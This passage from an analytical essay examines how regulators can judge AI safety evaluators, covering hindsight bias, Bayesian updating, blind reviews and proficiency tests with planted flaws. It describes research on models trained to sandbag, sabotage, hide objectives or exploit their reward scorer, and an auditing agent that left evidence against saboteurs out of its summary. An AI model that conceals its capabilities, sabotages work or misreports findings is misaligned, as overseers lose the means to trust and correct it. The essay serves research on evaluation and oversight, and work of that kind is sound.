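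Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested whether knowing about an accident changes people's judgement of a precaution. One group decided whether a city should pay for staff to tend a bridge through the coming winter, given the risk of flooding and ice. Two other groups heard the same expert testimony in a trial held after the bridge had been destroyed. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, whereas 56.9% of those who knew about the accident said the city should have taken it. A judge had warned one of the trial groups that it is hard to judge how likely an event was after it has happened, but the warning made no significant difference.

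More than half of the jurors would therefore have blamed the city for a choice that three-quarters of people in its position would have made. A regulator investigating a false assurance is in much the same situation. If she asks whether the evaluator should have run one more test, the answer will seem obvious, because she knows which test would have found the problem. When she applies the counterfactual test for a miss, she can judge whether a competent evaluator would have found the problem only as well as she can set that knowledge aside.

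Experience may reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. Duh and Lin (2010), in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, tested judges in Taiwan. Judges who knew that a company had gone bankrupt rated its auditor's work significantly lower, but those with more years on the bench were less affected.

People accused of missing a failure can also exploit hindsight bias as a defence. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after allegations of a €3.2 billion accounting fraud. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) recounts that the EU's markets authority then reviewed Germany's two financial watchdogs and found deficiencies. One watchdog replied that the findings were "distorted by hindsight bias". The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts as early as April 2015, which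 makes that defence less convincing. But newspapers also question companies that turn out to be honest. To judge the watchdogs fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many companies had attracted similar articles but never collapsed.

### Too harsh and too lenient

Financial auditors are the closest parallel to AI evaluators. They examine a company's claims, report to outsiders, and face an inquiry if a company they approved collapses. Many experiments have found that people judge an auditor to be more negligent after learning that the company failed, and researchers often treated any such change in judgement as bias.

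Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, noted that people should generally judge an auditor more harshly after a failure, because careless auditors have more failures. The change in judgement is biased only if it is too large or too small. To test for bias, they compared people's judgements with those of a Bayesian judge who started from the same beliefs.

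Suppose careless auditors miss a certain kind of fraud 40% of the time and careful ones miss it 10% of the time. Careless auditors are then four times as likely to miss it, so a miss should multiply the odds that an auditor was careless by four.

| | First juror | Second juror |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the auditor was careless, before hearing of the fraud | 5% | 50% |
| What the belief should become | 17% | 80% |
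| What the juror says | 30% | 65% |
| Error | Too harsh | Too lenient |

Both jurors became more suspicious when they heard about the fraud. An experiment that only compared people who knew the outcome with people who didn't would show the same shift towards harsher judgement in both jurors, and wouldn't reveal that the second had judged the auditor too leniently.

Peecher and Piercey found that people were too harsh when the Bayesian probability of negligence was fairly low and too lenient when it was fairly high. They had predicted both errors from prospect theory, according to which people facing risk give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the change from harshness to leniency at a probability of about 40%. Civil courts usually ask whether negligence is more likely than not, so people are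 too lenient in the cases that the injured party ought to win.

If the same pattern holds for AI evaluators, people who trusted an evaluator will overreact to its first failure and people who doubted it will underreact. A regulator who was 90% sure that an evaluator was an A, and then sees one failure in 20 clearances, should put the chance that it is a B at 32%, in the range where people are too harsh. A regulator who started at even odds should put it at 81%, where people are too lenient. This is speculative, because the experiments were about negligence rather than detection rates, and supporters of an evaluator may make excuses for it.

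Auditors also work differently when they expect to be judged unfairly. In Bigus and Georgiou's model, auditors foresee that judges will underestimate their effort. If the bias is mild, they check more than is efficient and charge more for it, but if it is strong, they give up trying to satisfy the judge and do the efficient amount. AI evaluators can protect themselves more easily, by adding so many caveats that their report no longer contains a verdict they could be blamed for.

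### What a fair update looks like

An evaluator whose assurances fail is more likely to be a bad one, so thinking less of an evaluator after a failure isn't always bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not systematically treating outcomes as possible evidence of how good a decision was. Some hindsight bias may even be a side effect of learning. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, described in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their own earlier guesses as closer to the truth, but also became better at estimating the values of new objects.

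Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer doesn't already know what the decision-maker knew, because the reviewer can infer some of it from the outcome. Outcomes can also help people estimate the odds in similar cases later. But if the reviewer has all the information that the decision-maker had, the outcome is no evidence of the quality of that decision.

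A regulator should therefore judge whether an evaluator was negligent only by what it knew or could have found out at the time. But when she decides whether to rely on the evaluator next year, she should count the failure even if the work looked reasonable, because it shows that the evaluator's method can miss dangers.

She should let the failure change her judgement only by its likelihood ratio. Evaluator B is about 4.3 times as likely as Evaluator A to have one failure in 20 clearances, so she should divide her prior odds in favour of A by 4.3.

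| Chance that the evaluator is an A, before seeing the record | After 20 clearances with no failure | After 20 clearances with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28% | 7% |
| 50% | 54% | 19% |
| 75% | 78% | 41% |
| 90% | 91% | 68% |

A regulator who had good reasons to be 90% confident that an evaluator is an A should still think it probably is one after one failure. She would be overreacting if she dropped it from her registry as incompetent. But she should lower her confidence below 90%, because the failure is evidence even though everyone makes mistakes. The figure of 4.3 applies only if the evaluator had a proper chance to find the danger.

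If an evaluator misses the same flaw in two systems, and one system causes a brief outage while the other causes deaths, the two misses are equally good evidence about the evaluator's detection rate. Severity should affect how we judge the evaluator only if worse dangers are easier to find, because missing one would then suggest weaker work. But people react strongly to severity, as the anaesthetists did.

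The regulator can also easily count the same failure twice. Suppose she divides the odds by 4.3 for the failure and then asks experts to review the evaluator's file. If they know about the failure, they will probably rate the work lower because of it. She will then treat their low rating as new evidence, although it partly reflects the failure she has already counted.

### Which remedies work

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome, the simplest remedy, does little. Fischhoff's students could hardly do it, and the judge's warning in the bridge trial failed. In research on auditing, instructions that explain why the outcome is irrelevant, or that stress how serious the evaluation is, have worked better than a bare warning.

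Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* compared three other remedies in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. Either nothing happens, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table shows how the deaths affected participants' judgements of the farmer.

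| Remedy | Negligence | Blame | Deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Participants estimate the risk before learning the ending | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Participants read both endings, then learn which one happened | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert says the chance of a flood was 5% | 0.28, not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first helped only a little. Considering the other ending worked much better. In that experiment, the effects without a remedy were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment, larger than those in the table's first row. The expert's figure removed most of the effect on negligence, although more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above 5%. A second story, about a driver speeding through a junction, gave broadly similar results.

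A regulator could easily adopt the second of these remedies. Before judging an evaluator, reviewers would write down how the same assurance might have turned out well, and what they would then have thought of it. The expert's figure is harder to copy, because nobody knows the true base rate of dangerous AI systems. A probability that the evaluator or an outside forecaster recorded before the outcome could take its place. It might be wrong, but the outcome could not have influenced it. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose the expert carefully because the expert's figure has so much influence, and the same applies to choosing a forecaster.

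Judging the work against a standard written beforehand should also help, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, a dissertation on lawsuits against auditors, found that knowing the outcome changed jurors' views of how much work an auditor ought to do in general. Professional standards leave room for interpretation, so jurors could expect more of the auditor after a failure without noticing the change. A standard such as "at least 200 runs with internet access, and a person reads every flagged transcript" leaves much less room for this than "adequate testing for deception". But a specific standard can still be a poor one, and an evaluator who follows it fully can miss a danger that its writers didn't foresee.

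All of these remedies work by making people rely less on the outcome, which isn't always an improvement. Grenier and colleagues found that most earlier remedies reduced excessive harshness but made excessive leniency worse. They designed a new one that reduced both errors if people used it early when deliberating. A regulator who hides the outcome from her reviewers still needs to take it into account afterwards.

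### A blind review of a failed case

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the most thorough remedy, because they can't be influenced by something they don't know. In Fischhoff's first experiment and the bridge study, the participants who didn't know the outcome were in effect blind reviewers, and the researchers measured bias by comparing the other participants' answers with theirs.

Suppose an evaluator has cleared 20 similar systems, one of which later broke into an outside network. The regulator could run a blind review in four steps:

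1. Her staff collect all 20 files and remove everything written after each clearance, along with names and other identifying details.
2. They check that the systems are alike in capability and that the evaluator had similar access to each. They don't match the files on how thorough the testing was, since that is what the reviewers have to judge.
3. Reviewers who don't know that any system failed rate each file against a standard written beforehand.
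4. The regulator reveals which file belonged to the failed system and adds the failure to her calculation once.

The failed file's rank is the first thing to check. If the evaluator's work on that system was no worse than usual, the file has a one in 20 chance of coming last, so coming last is fairly good evidence of a lapse. With only nine other files, the chance would be one in ten. Adding reviewers would make the ratings more accurate but wouldn't change that chance.

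The other 19 files show what the evaluator's ordinary work is like, and they can easily shift a regulator's estimate more than the failure did, in either direction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that blind reviewers find 20% of an A's files inadequate and 60% of a B's. Each inadequate file divides the odds in favour of A by three, and each adequate one doubles them. A regulator who began at even odds and has counted the failure puts the probability of A at 19% before the review. If the reviewers find six of the 20 files inadequate, she should move to 84%. If they find eight, she should move to 13%.

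Those figures depend heavily on assuming that good reviewers can distinguish an A's work from a B's by reading the files, and that each file is independent evidence. If the evaluator reused one flawed method in all 20 cases, the files are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The regulator can also measure how much knowing the outcome would have distorted the review, by giving the same files to a second group who know which system failed. If three in ten blind reviewers and six in ten informed ones call the failed system's file inadequate, half of the informed reviewers' criticism comes from knowing the result. A shift of 30 percentage points is about what the anaesthetists showed. It would give a good evaluator (an A) with one unlucky case a 50% chance of an inadequate rating on that case, instead of 20%.

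Blind review is hard to arrange for the best-known evaluators. METR has given only six public assurances, and any specialist would recognise a file on Claude Mythos 5 with the name removed. Blind review suits firms that have many clients and evaluate less famous systems. For the best-known evaluators, reviewers could instead rate each file soon after the evaluator gives its assurance, before anyone knows the outcome.

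### A quiet year

Outcome bias also leads people to judge unwise decisions favourably when they end well, according to Lewis and Simmons's (2020) summary of earlier research. The heart operation studies had no group that rated the decision without being told an outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from extra credit for success and how much from extra blame for failure.

For AI evaluators, undeserved credit may be the more common error, because most assurances end well whatever their quality. A single clean result, such as METR's first assurance, should raise a reader's probability for A from 50% to only about 50.2%, and anyone much more confident than that is probably giving METR credit for the models' good behaviour. Similarly, Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins made its audit of Mythos 5 much easier to criticise, although it did not change how thorough the audit had been.

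Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Suppose each dangerous system that B wrongly clears has a 10% chance of failing visibly within a year. After a year, about nine of B's ten false assurances will look like successes, and a regulator who investigates only visible failures will examine about one of the ten. A regulator who instead picked ten of B's clearances at random could expect blind reviewers to find about six inadequate, even in a year when nothing went wrong.

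## Can evaluators be tested on cases whose answers are known?

In a proficiency test, a regulator gives evaluators cases she has prepared and whose correct answers she knows, so she can count their mistakes at once without waiting for accidents. If she samples an evaluator's clearances instead, she has to rely on reviewers' opinions of the work, because nobody knows which of the cleared systems are dangerous.

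### How a proficiency test works

Medical laboratories have been tested this way for decades. In the United States, an approved organiser typically sends each laboratory five samples three times a year for each substance it measures. Staff must handle the samples as they would a patient's and may not compare results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory usually needs four correct answers out of five to pass, or all five for blood groups. A laboratory that fails repeatedly may have to stop offering that test.

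A proficiency test for AI evaluators could follow similar steps:

1. A neutral body collects some AI models and gives half of them a planted flaw, which is a defect that someone puts into a system on purpose, such as a habit of sabotaging certain code.
2. It records the answers and the scoring rules before anyone else sees the models.
3. Several evaluators examine the same models separately, with the same access and time, without knowing how many are flawed.
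4. Each evaluator gives a verdict on every model and describes any flaw it found.
5. The neutral body counts the hits, misses and false alarms.

With 30 flawed models and 30 harmless ones, the results might look like this.

| | Flaws found | Flaws missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluator B | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Evaluator C, which clears everything | 0 | 30 | 0 |
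| An evaluator that flags everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |

C, whose real clearances would be 98% correct, fails completely. The harmless models are there to expose the evaluator in the last row.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers of such tests. They must be competent and impartial, and must check that the test items are alike and stable enough for a fair comparison. They must also establish the right answers by a documented method, plan the statistics in advance, and guard against participants colluding or falsifying results. Organisers must keep participants' identities confidential unless the participants agree otherwise. Confidentiality encourages evaluators to take part, but it prevents the public from learning which evaluators did badly. A regulator could make publishing the scores a condition of joining its registry.

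Giving every evaluator the same test case is easier with AI than with blood, because a model can be copied exactly. Establishing the right answers is harder, because the organiser knows which flaws it planted, but a supposedly harmless model may have a natural flaw that nobody has noticed. An evaluator that reported this flaw would deserve credit, but a careless organiser would record a false alarm.

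### What 30 planted flaws are worth

Only 2% of the systems in the worked example are dangerous, but an organiser can make half of the test cases dangerous, or all of them. The formula that required about 1,460 real clearances from each evaluator to tell A from B requires far fewer planted flaws:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5)² ≈ 17

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives about 20. If an evaluator finds 27 flaws out of 30, the likelihood ratio in favour of A over B is

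(0.9²⁷ × 0.1³) / 0.5³⁰ ≈ 62,000

Twenty clean clearances gave a ratio of about 1.2. An evaluator guessing by coin toss would find at least 27 of the 30 about four times in a million. The theorems about ignorant experts who pass every test are also less worrying here, because the tester chooses the cases and can do so at random.

The figure of 62,000 holds only if planted flaws resemble real ones. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that skill at finding planted flaws is unrelated to skill at finding real ones, and that in that case every score from 0 to 30 would be equally likely for both an A and a B. The ratio then falls to about 67. If she puts that chance at 50%, the ratio falls to about 8, which would still raise the probability that the evaluator is an A from 50% to 89%. Using 300 planted flaws instead of 30, with the same share found, would raise the 67 only to about 210.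 After the first few dozen cases, an organiser should therefore spend its money on making the flaws realistic.

Testing for false alarms takes more cases than testing for detection. An evaluator that flags none of 30 harmless models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%, by the same 95% standard as before. To rule out the 5% rate that made most of A's warnings false, an evaluator would have to flag none of 59 harmless models.

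### Fingerprints, bullets and handwriting

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI committee later recommended studying how accurate fingerprint examiners are. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes the resulting study as "black box", meaning that it measured whether examiners' conclusions were right and ignored how they reached them.

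In a 2011 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match for 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85% wrongly ruled out at least one true match. Independent checks of the same pairs by a second examiner caught all the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions.

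Fingerprint examiners have good reason to accept more missed matches than false ones, since a false match can send an innocent person to prison. People who rely on AI evaluators may prefer more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, because a missed danger can be worse than an unnecessary delay. A single accuracy score would not show which of these errors an evaluator makes more often.

Fingerprint examiners also sometimes change their own decisions when they see the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions, and most of the changed ones became "inconclusive". An organiser could measure the consistency of AI evaluators in the same way by including a disguised copy of an earlier case.

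Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 volunteer examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The false-match rate was below 1% for both, and the missed-match rate was 2.9% for bullets and 1.9% for cartridge cases. But a small group of examiners made most of the errors. If AI evaluators differ as much in accuracy, a good average score for the field would not justify trusting a particular firm.

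The organiser also has to decide how to count inconclusive answers. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticised how a study of handwriting experts counted them. The experts wrongly attributed samples by different people to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Without the inconclusive answers, the rate was 3.6%. The choice could matter far more for AI evaluators, who often hedge. Suppose an evaluator calls 20 of 30 flawed models inconclusive and finds the flaw in nine of the other ten. The detection rate is 90% if the organiser ignores inconclusive answers and 30% if she counts them as misses. She should publish both figures.

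### Tests that nobody announces

All of these examiners knew they were taking part in a study. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on the same problem in crime laboratories, cites two reasons why declared tests may exaggerate accuracy. Some scholars found the test items too easy, and others found that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A 1977 American study sent laboratories both declared samples and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories made both kinds of error more often on the disguised samples.

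The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has put disguised tests into its ordinary casework since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff outside the testing sections invent a suspect and an offence, prepare evidence with a known answer, and submit it through the police property room. By 2018 the laboratory was aiming for test cases to make up 5% of each section's work.

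By the end of that year the centre had submitted 973 blind cases and completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests. Some had forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". The centre gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for a correct guess and charges them a dollar for a wrong one. It uses their reasons for suspecting a case to make later tests harder to recognise.

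The perfect score is impressive, but it covers several different skills. Analysts knew that 40 of the firearms cases were tests, and only a colleague's conclusions were hidden from them. Without those 40 and the 51 cases that analysts spotted, 810 remain, all free of errors, which puts an upper limit of about 0.4% on the error rate for the centre as a whole. The firearms section had 25 fully blind cases, and without the three that examiners recognised, its limit is about 13%.

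Blind cases can also reveal mistakes made before or after the analysis. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and their handling of the evidence made that work impossible. The centre then added another check. A declared test of drug analysis would probably have missed the problem, because it would not have included the fingerprint request. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests was a similar mistake, which an examination of the evaluators' hacking expertise would not have found.

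Airports also test baggage screeners on cases whose answers are known. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags, then shows the screener whether she caught the false threat. The airport can measure each screener's detection rate without waiting for real threats.

Screeners need this practice partly because people often miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one. When only one image in 100 contained a target, they missed 30%, partly because they stopped searching sooner.

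A test in which half of the models are flawed could therefore make evaluators look much more reliable than they are. If A's misses rose in the same proportion as the volunteers' did, A would find 90% of flaws in the test but only about 57% in ordinary work. This is speculative, because an evaluator that spends weeks on one model isn't much like someone glancing at a screen. But a person who reviews thousands of transcripts flagged by an automated tool could easily be affected in the same way. Regularly planting dangerous cases would measure the problem and might also reduce it, by making such cases less rare.

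Blind tests would be slow for the best-known evaluators. If planted cases made up 5% of METR's assurances, METR would need about 70 years to encounter 20 of them. A developer would also have to help deceive METR by presenting a doctored model as genuine. Blind tests are more practical for smaller pieces of work. A developer could put a few planted transcripts among the thousands that a monitor reads each day. An organiser could also put a deliberate mistake into the data behind a risk report and see which reviewers find it. The mistake could copy a real one, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no".

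### Auditing games

AI researchers have begun to run their own proficiency tests, called auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, did not. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result is better evidence of how hard that flaw was to find than of how many flaws such teams usually catch.

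*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a team five models. Two were sandbagging, or concealing how capable they were, and the other three were harmless decoys. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and accused all three decoys. After another 80 hours with more powerful techniques, it had classified two correctly, while random guessing would get two and a half right on average.

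Without the decoys, the team's first attempt would have looked like a detection rate of 50%, and nobody would have noticed the false alarms. Even that 50% is very uncertain, because one success in two attempts is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that they had too few models to estimate rates.

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit with more success. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, identified all five correctly within two hours with help from an automated agent. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but omitted it when combining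 thousands of transcripts into an overall report.

Finding three saboteurs out of three is decent but not strong evidence. An evaluator with A's detection rate would find all three 73% of the time, and one with B's would 12.5% of the time, a ratio of about 6. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably catch a Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

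#### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start again with no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can run it hundreds of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI investigator the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 game. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigators run in parallel. Another of their agents, which looks for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many transcripts it produced.

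*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

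The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Success rates differed widely between behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

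An organiser could give the same evaluator a good or a bad score by choosing different models for the test. AuditBench also can't measure false alarms properly, because all its models have a planted behaviour. An investigator that always named ten plausible faults would never be penalised there for accusing a harmless model.

#### Sabotaged research

Evaluators also review research, and they can be tested on research with deliberately planted flaws. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. An expert at Redwood Research carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. Twenty-five human auditors, working with AI assistants, each had 90 minutes per case to read the full record and could rerun the experiments.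 The researchers told them that half the cases were sabotaged.

The auditors did little better than chance. Given a randomly chosen pair of one sabotaged case and one honest case, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59% of the time, with a margin of error from 37% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows what the results would have been if the auditors had raised the alarm at two different levels of suspicion.

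| Auditor raises the alarm when at least | Sabotaged cases caught | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 54% sure of sabotage | 51% | 31% |
| 30% sure of sabotage | 82% | 73% |

At the stricter level, these auditors had about the same detection rate as Evaluator B but a far higher false-alarm rate. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of real research were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' warnings would be correct. A clearance would lower the chance of sabotage only slightly, from 1% to about 0.7%.

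The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 was more suspicious of the sabotaged case 73% of the time, and it fully identified 32% of the flaws, compared with 17% for the humans. The differences might be due to chance, since all the sabotage came from one person and there were only ten research questions.

Combining auditors helped, but less than it would have if their mistakes were independent. A single human audit scored 22% on identifying the flaws, with half marks for a partial diagnosis. Taking the better answer from two audits raised the score to 34%, compared with about 39% if the misses had been independent. For 16 of the 33 flaws, none of the three to six people who examined the case gave even a partial diagnosis. AI auditors found some flaws that every human had missed, so a mixed team may work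 better than a larger team of people.

These rates don't apply directly to METR's reviews, because METR spends much longer than 90 minutes on a review and can question the developer's staff. The saboteur also knew the honest result before he began, an advantage that a real one might lack. But METR's reviews depend heavily on experiments that developers ran, and no one has published a comparable score for that kind of review.

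### When the answer is an opinion

A planted flaw provides a definite answer, but much of an evaluator's work is weighing arguments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to test this kind of judgement. They built 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked AI models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

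The answers are less certain than those in an auditing game. Ten researchers rated the proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly and gave the two proposals clearly different scores, and treated that researcher's preference as correct. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% therefore applies only to unusually clear cases.

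A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that too little effort went into both the researchers' and the models' judgments in *TASTE*. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used little computing and could not search the web. *TASTE* also has slightly too few pairs, since distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 77% of the time takes about 110 pairs per judge by the usual standards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has enough cases, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its answers are still opinions, because they are the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave.

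A high score on such a test would show that an evaluator agrees with its colleagues, but they could all be wrong about a risk in the same way. A regulator would learn more about how well an evaluator reviews arguments by planting definite errors in them, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data, and counting how many the evaluator finds.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow training may leave traces that a natural flaw would not. Planted flaws can also be harder to find, because researchers often train their models to deny them. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberate training may produce sandbagging that is harder to detect than the accidental kind. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a detection rate of 90% on planted flaws could correspond to almost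 any rate on natural ones.

A comparison between evaluators might still hold if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. If every evaluator found natural flaws half as often, A would catch 45% and B 25%, so A would still be better. But the results from AuditBench give some reason for doubt. On one group of models, tools that examine a model's internal workings raised the investigator's success rate from about 40% to 47%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Someone who tested only the first group would have recommended tools that lower the success rate on the second. An organiser should therefore plant flaws in several ways and report a separate score for each.

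A test of evaluators could also use natural flaws that somebody has already found. A developer that discovers a problem during training could keep a copy of the model and give it to outside evaluators before announcing anything. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a good case if the press had not reported what was wrong with it. Natural cases will be scarce and limited to flaws that somebody managed to find, but even ten would help show whether evaluators who score well on planted flaws also find natural ones.

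#### Dangers nobody has imagined

Testers can only plant dangers that someone has already thought of. Anthropic's audit found all three saboteurs in the test published in January 2026, but the company's later audit of Claude Mythos 5 did not reveal how recklessly that model would behave when signs of simulation and reality were mixed. The January test included nothing like this.

However, the organiser only has to think of a flaw that the evaluator hasn't. It can recruit people from outside the field to invent flaws, without telling evaluators what kind to look for. A score then measures how well an evaluator searches when it doesn't know what it is searching for, which is closer to the real task than checking a list. Low scores are more informative than high ones. An evaluator that misses half of the flaws people can imagine is unlikely to do better on flaws nobody has imagined, while one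 that finds them all may still miss something new.

#### Studying for the test

Evaluators will prepare for any test that affects their business, and some kinds of preparation make the score misleading. Bricken and colleagues admit that they used the hidden-objective game both to develop their investigator and to measure it, so its success rate may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, and their published results include behaviours from those 12. They have also released all the models, which helps other researchers but means the collection can't be used as a secret test.

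An organiser can deal with much of this by publishing one set of models for practice and keeping another secret for the test. It would have to replace the secret set after each round, since evaluators will remember the cases and may talk to one another. This needs permanent staff. Houston's laboratory spent little on supplies for most kinds of evidence, but Hundl and colleagues think a blind programme needs at least two people working full time. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could run the tests alongside any accreditation scheme.

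An evaluator that prepares by learning to find planted flaws has learned something useful if the flaws are varied enough. Preparation becomes a problem when evaluators learn to recognise the organiser's style, as Houston's analysts recognised test cases by their neat handwriting.

#### Old tests

Test cases go out of date quickly. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler et al., 2026) summarises an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks. Half were saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the top to be told apart. Older and smaller benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent this. These benchmarks test AI models in general, but automated auditors are AI models too, so secrecy alone probably won't keep a test of them useful for long.

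The models that evaluators examine change as well. AuditBench's main results come from versions of Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and an evaluator that can find flaws in those versions may struggle with a current model that is much better at recognising tests. Old scores can also be too low, since evaluators' tools improve. An organiser can date every score and run new rounds on recent models. Blood changes far less than AI does, yet medical laboratories receive new test samples about every four months.

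## Which other checks work without waiting for a disaster?

Planted flaws are the most direct test of an evaluator's skill, but somebody has to keep inventing new ones. A regulator can also inspect the files behind an evaluator's ordinary work, have someone repeat part of that work, check the evaluator's qualifications, or score its predictions about events that will happen soon.

### Repeating the work

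Some of the best evidence that repeating an auditor's work improves auditing comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client.

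Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and a random draw put about half of them under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It averaged 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid.
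- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat visits found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms.

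Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall in emissions at 28% and reports that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

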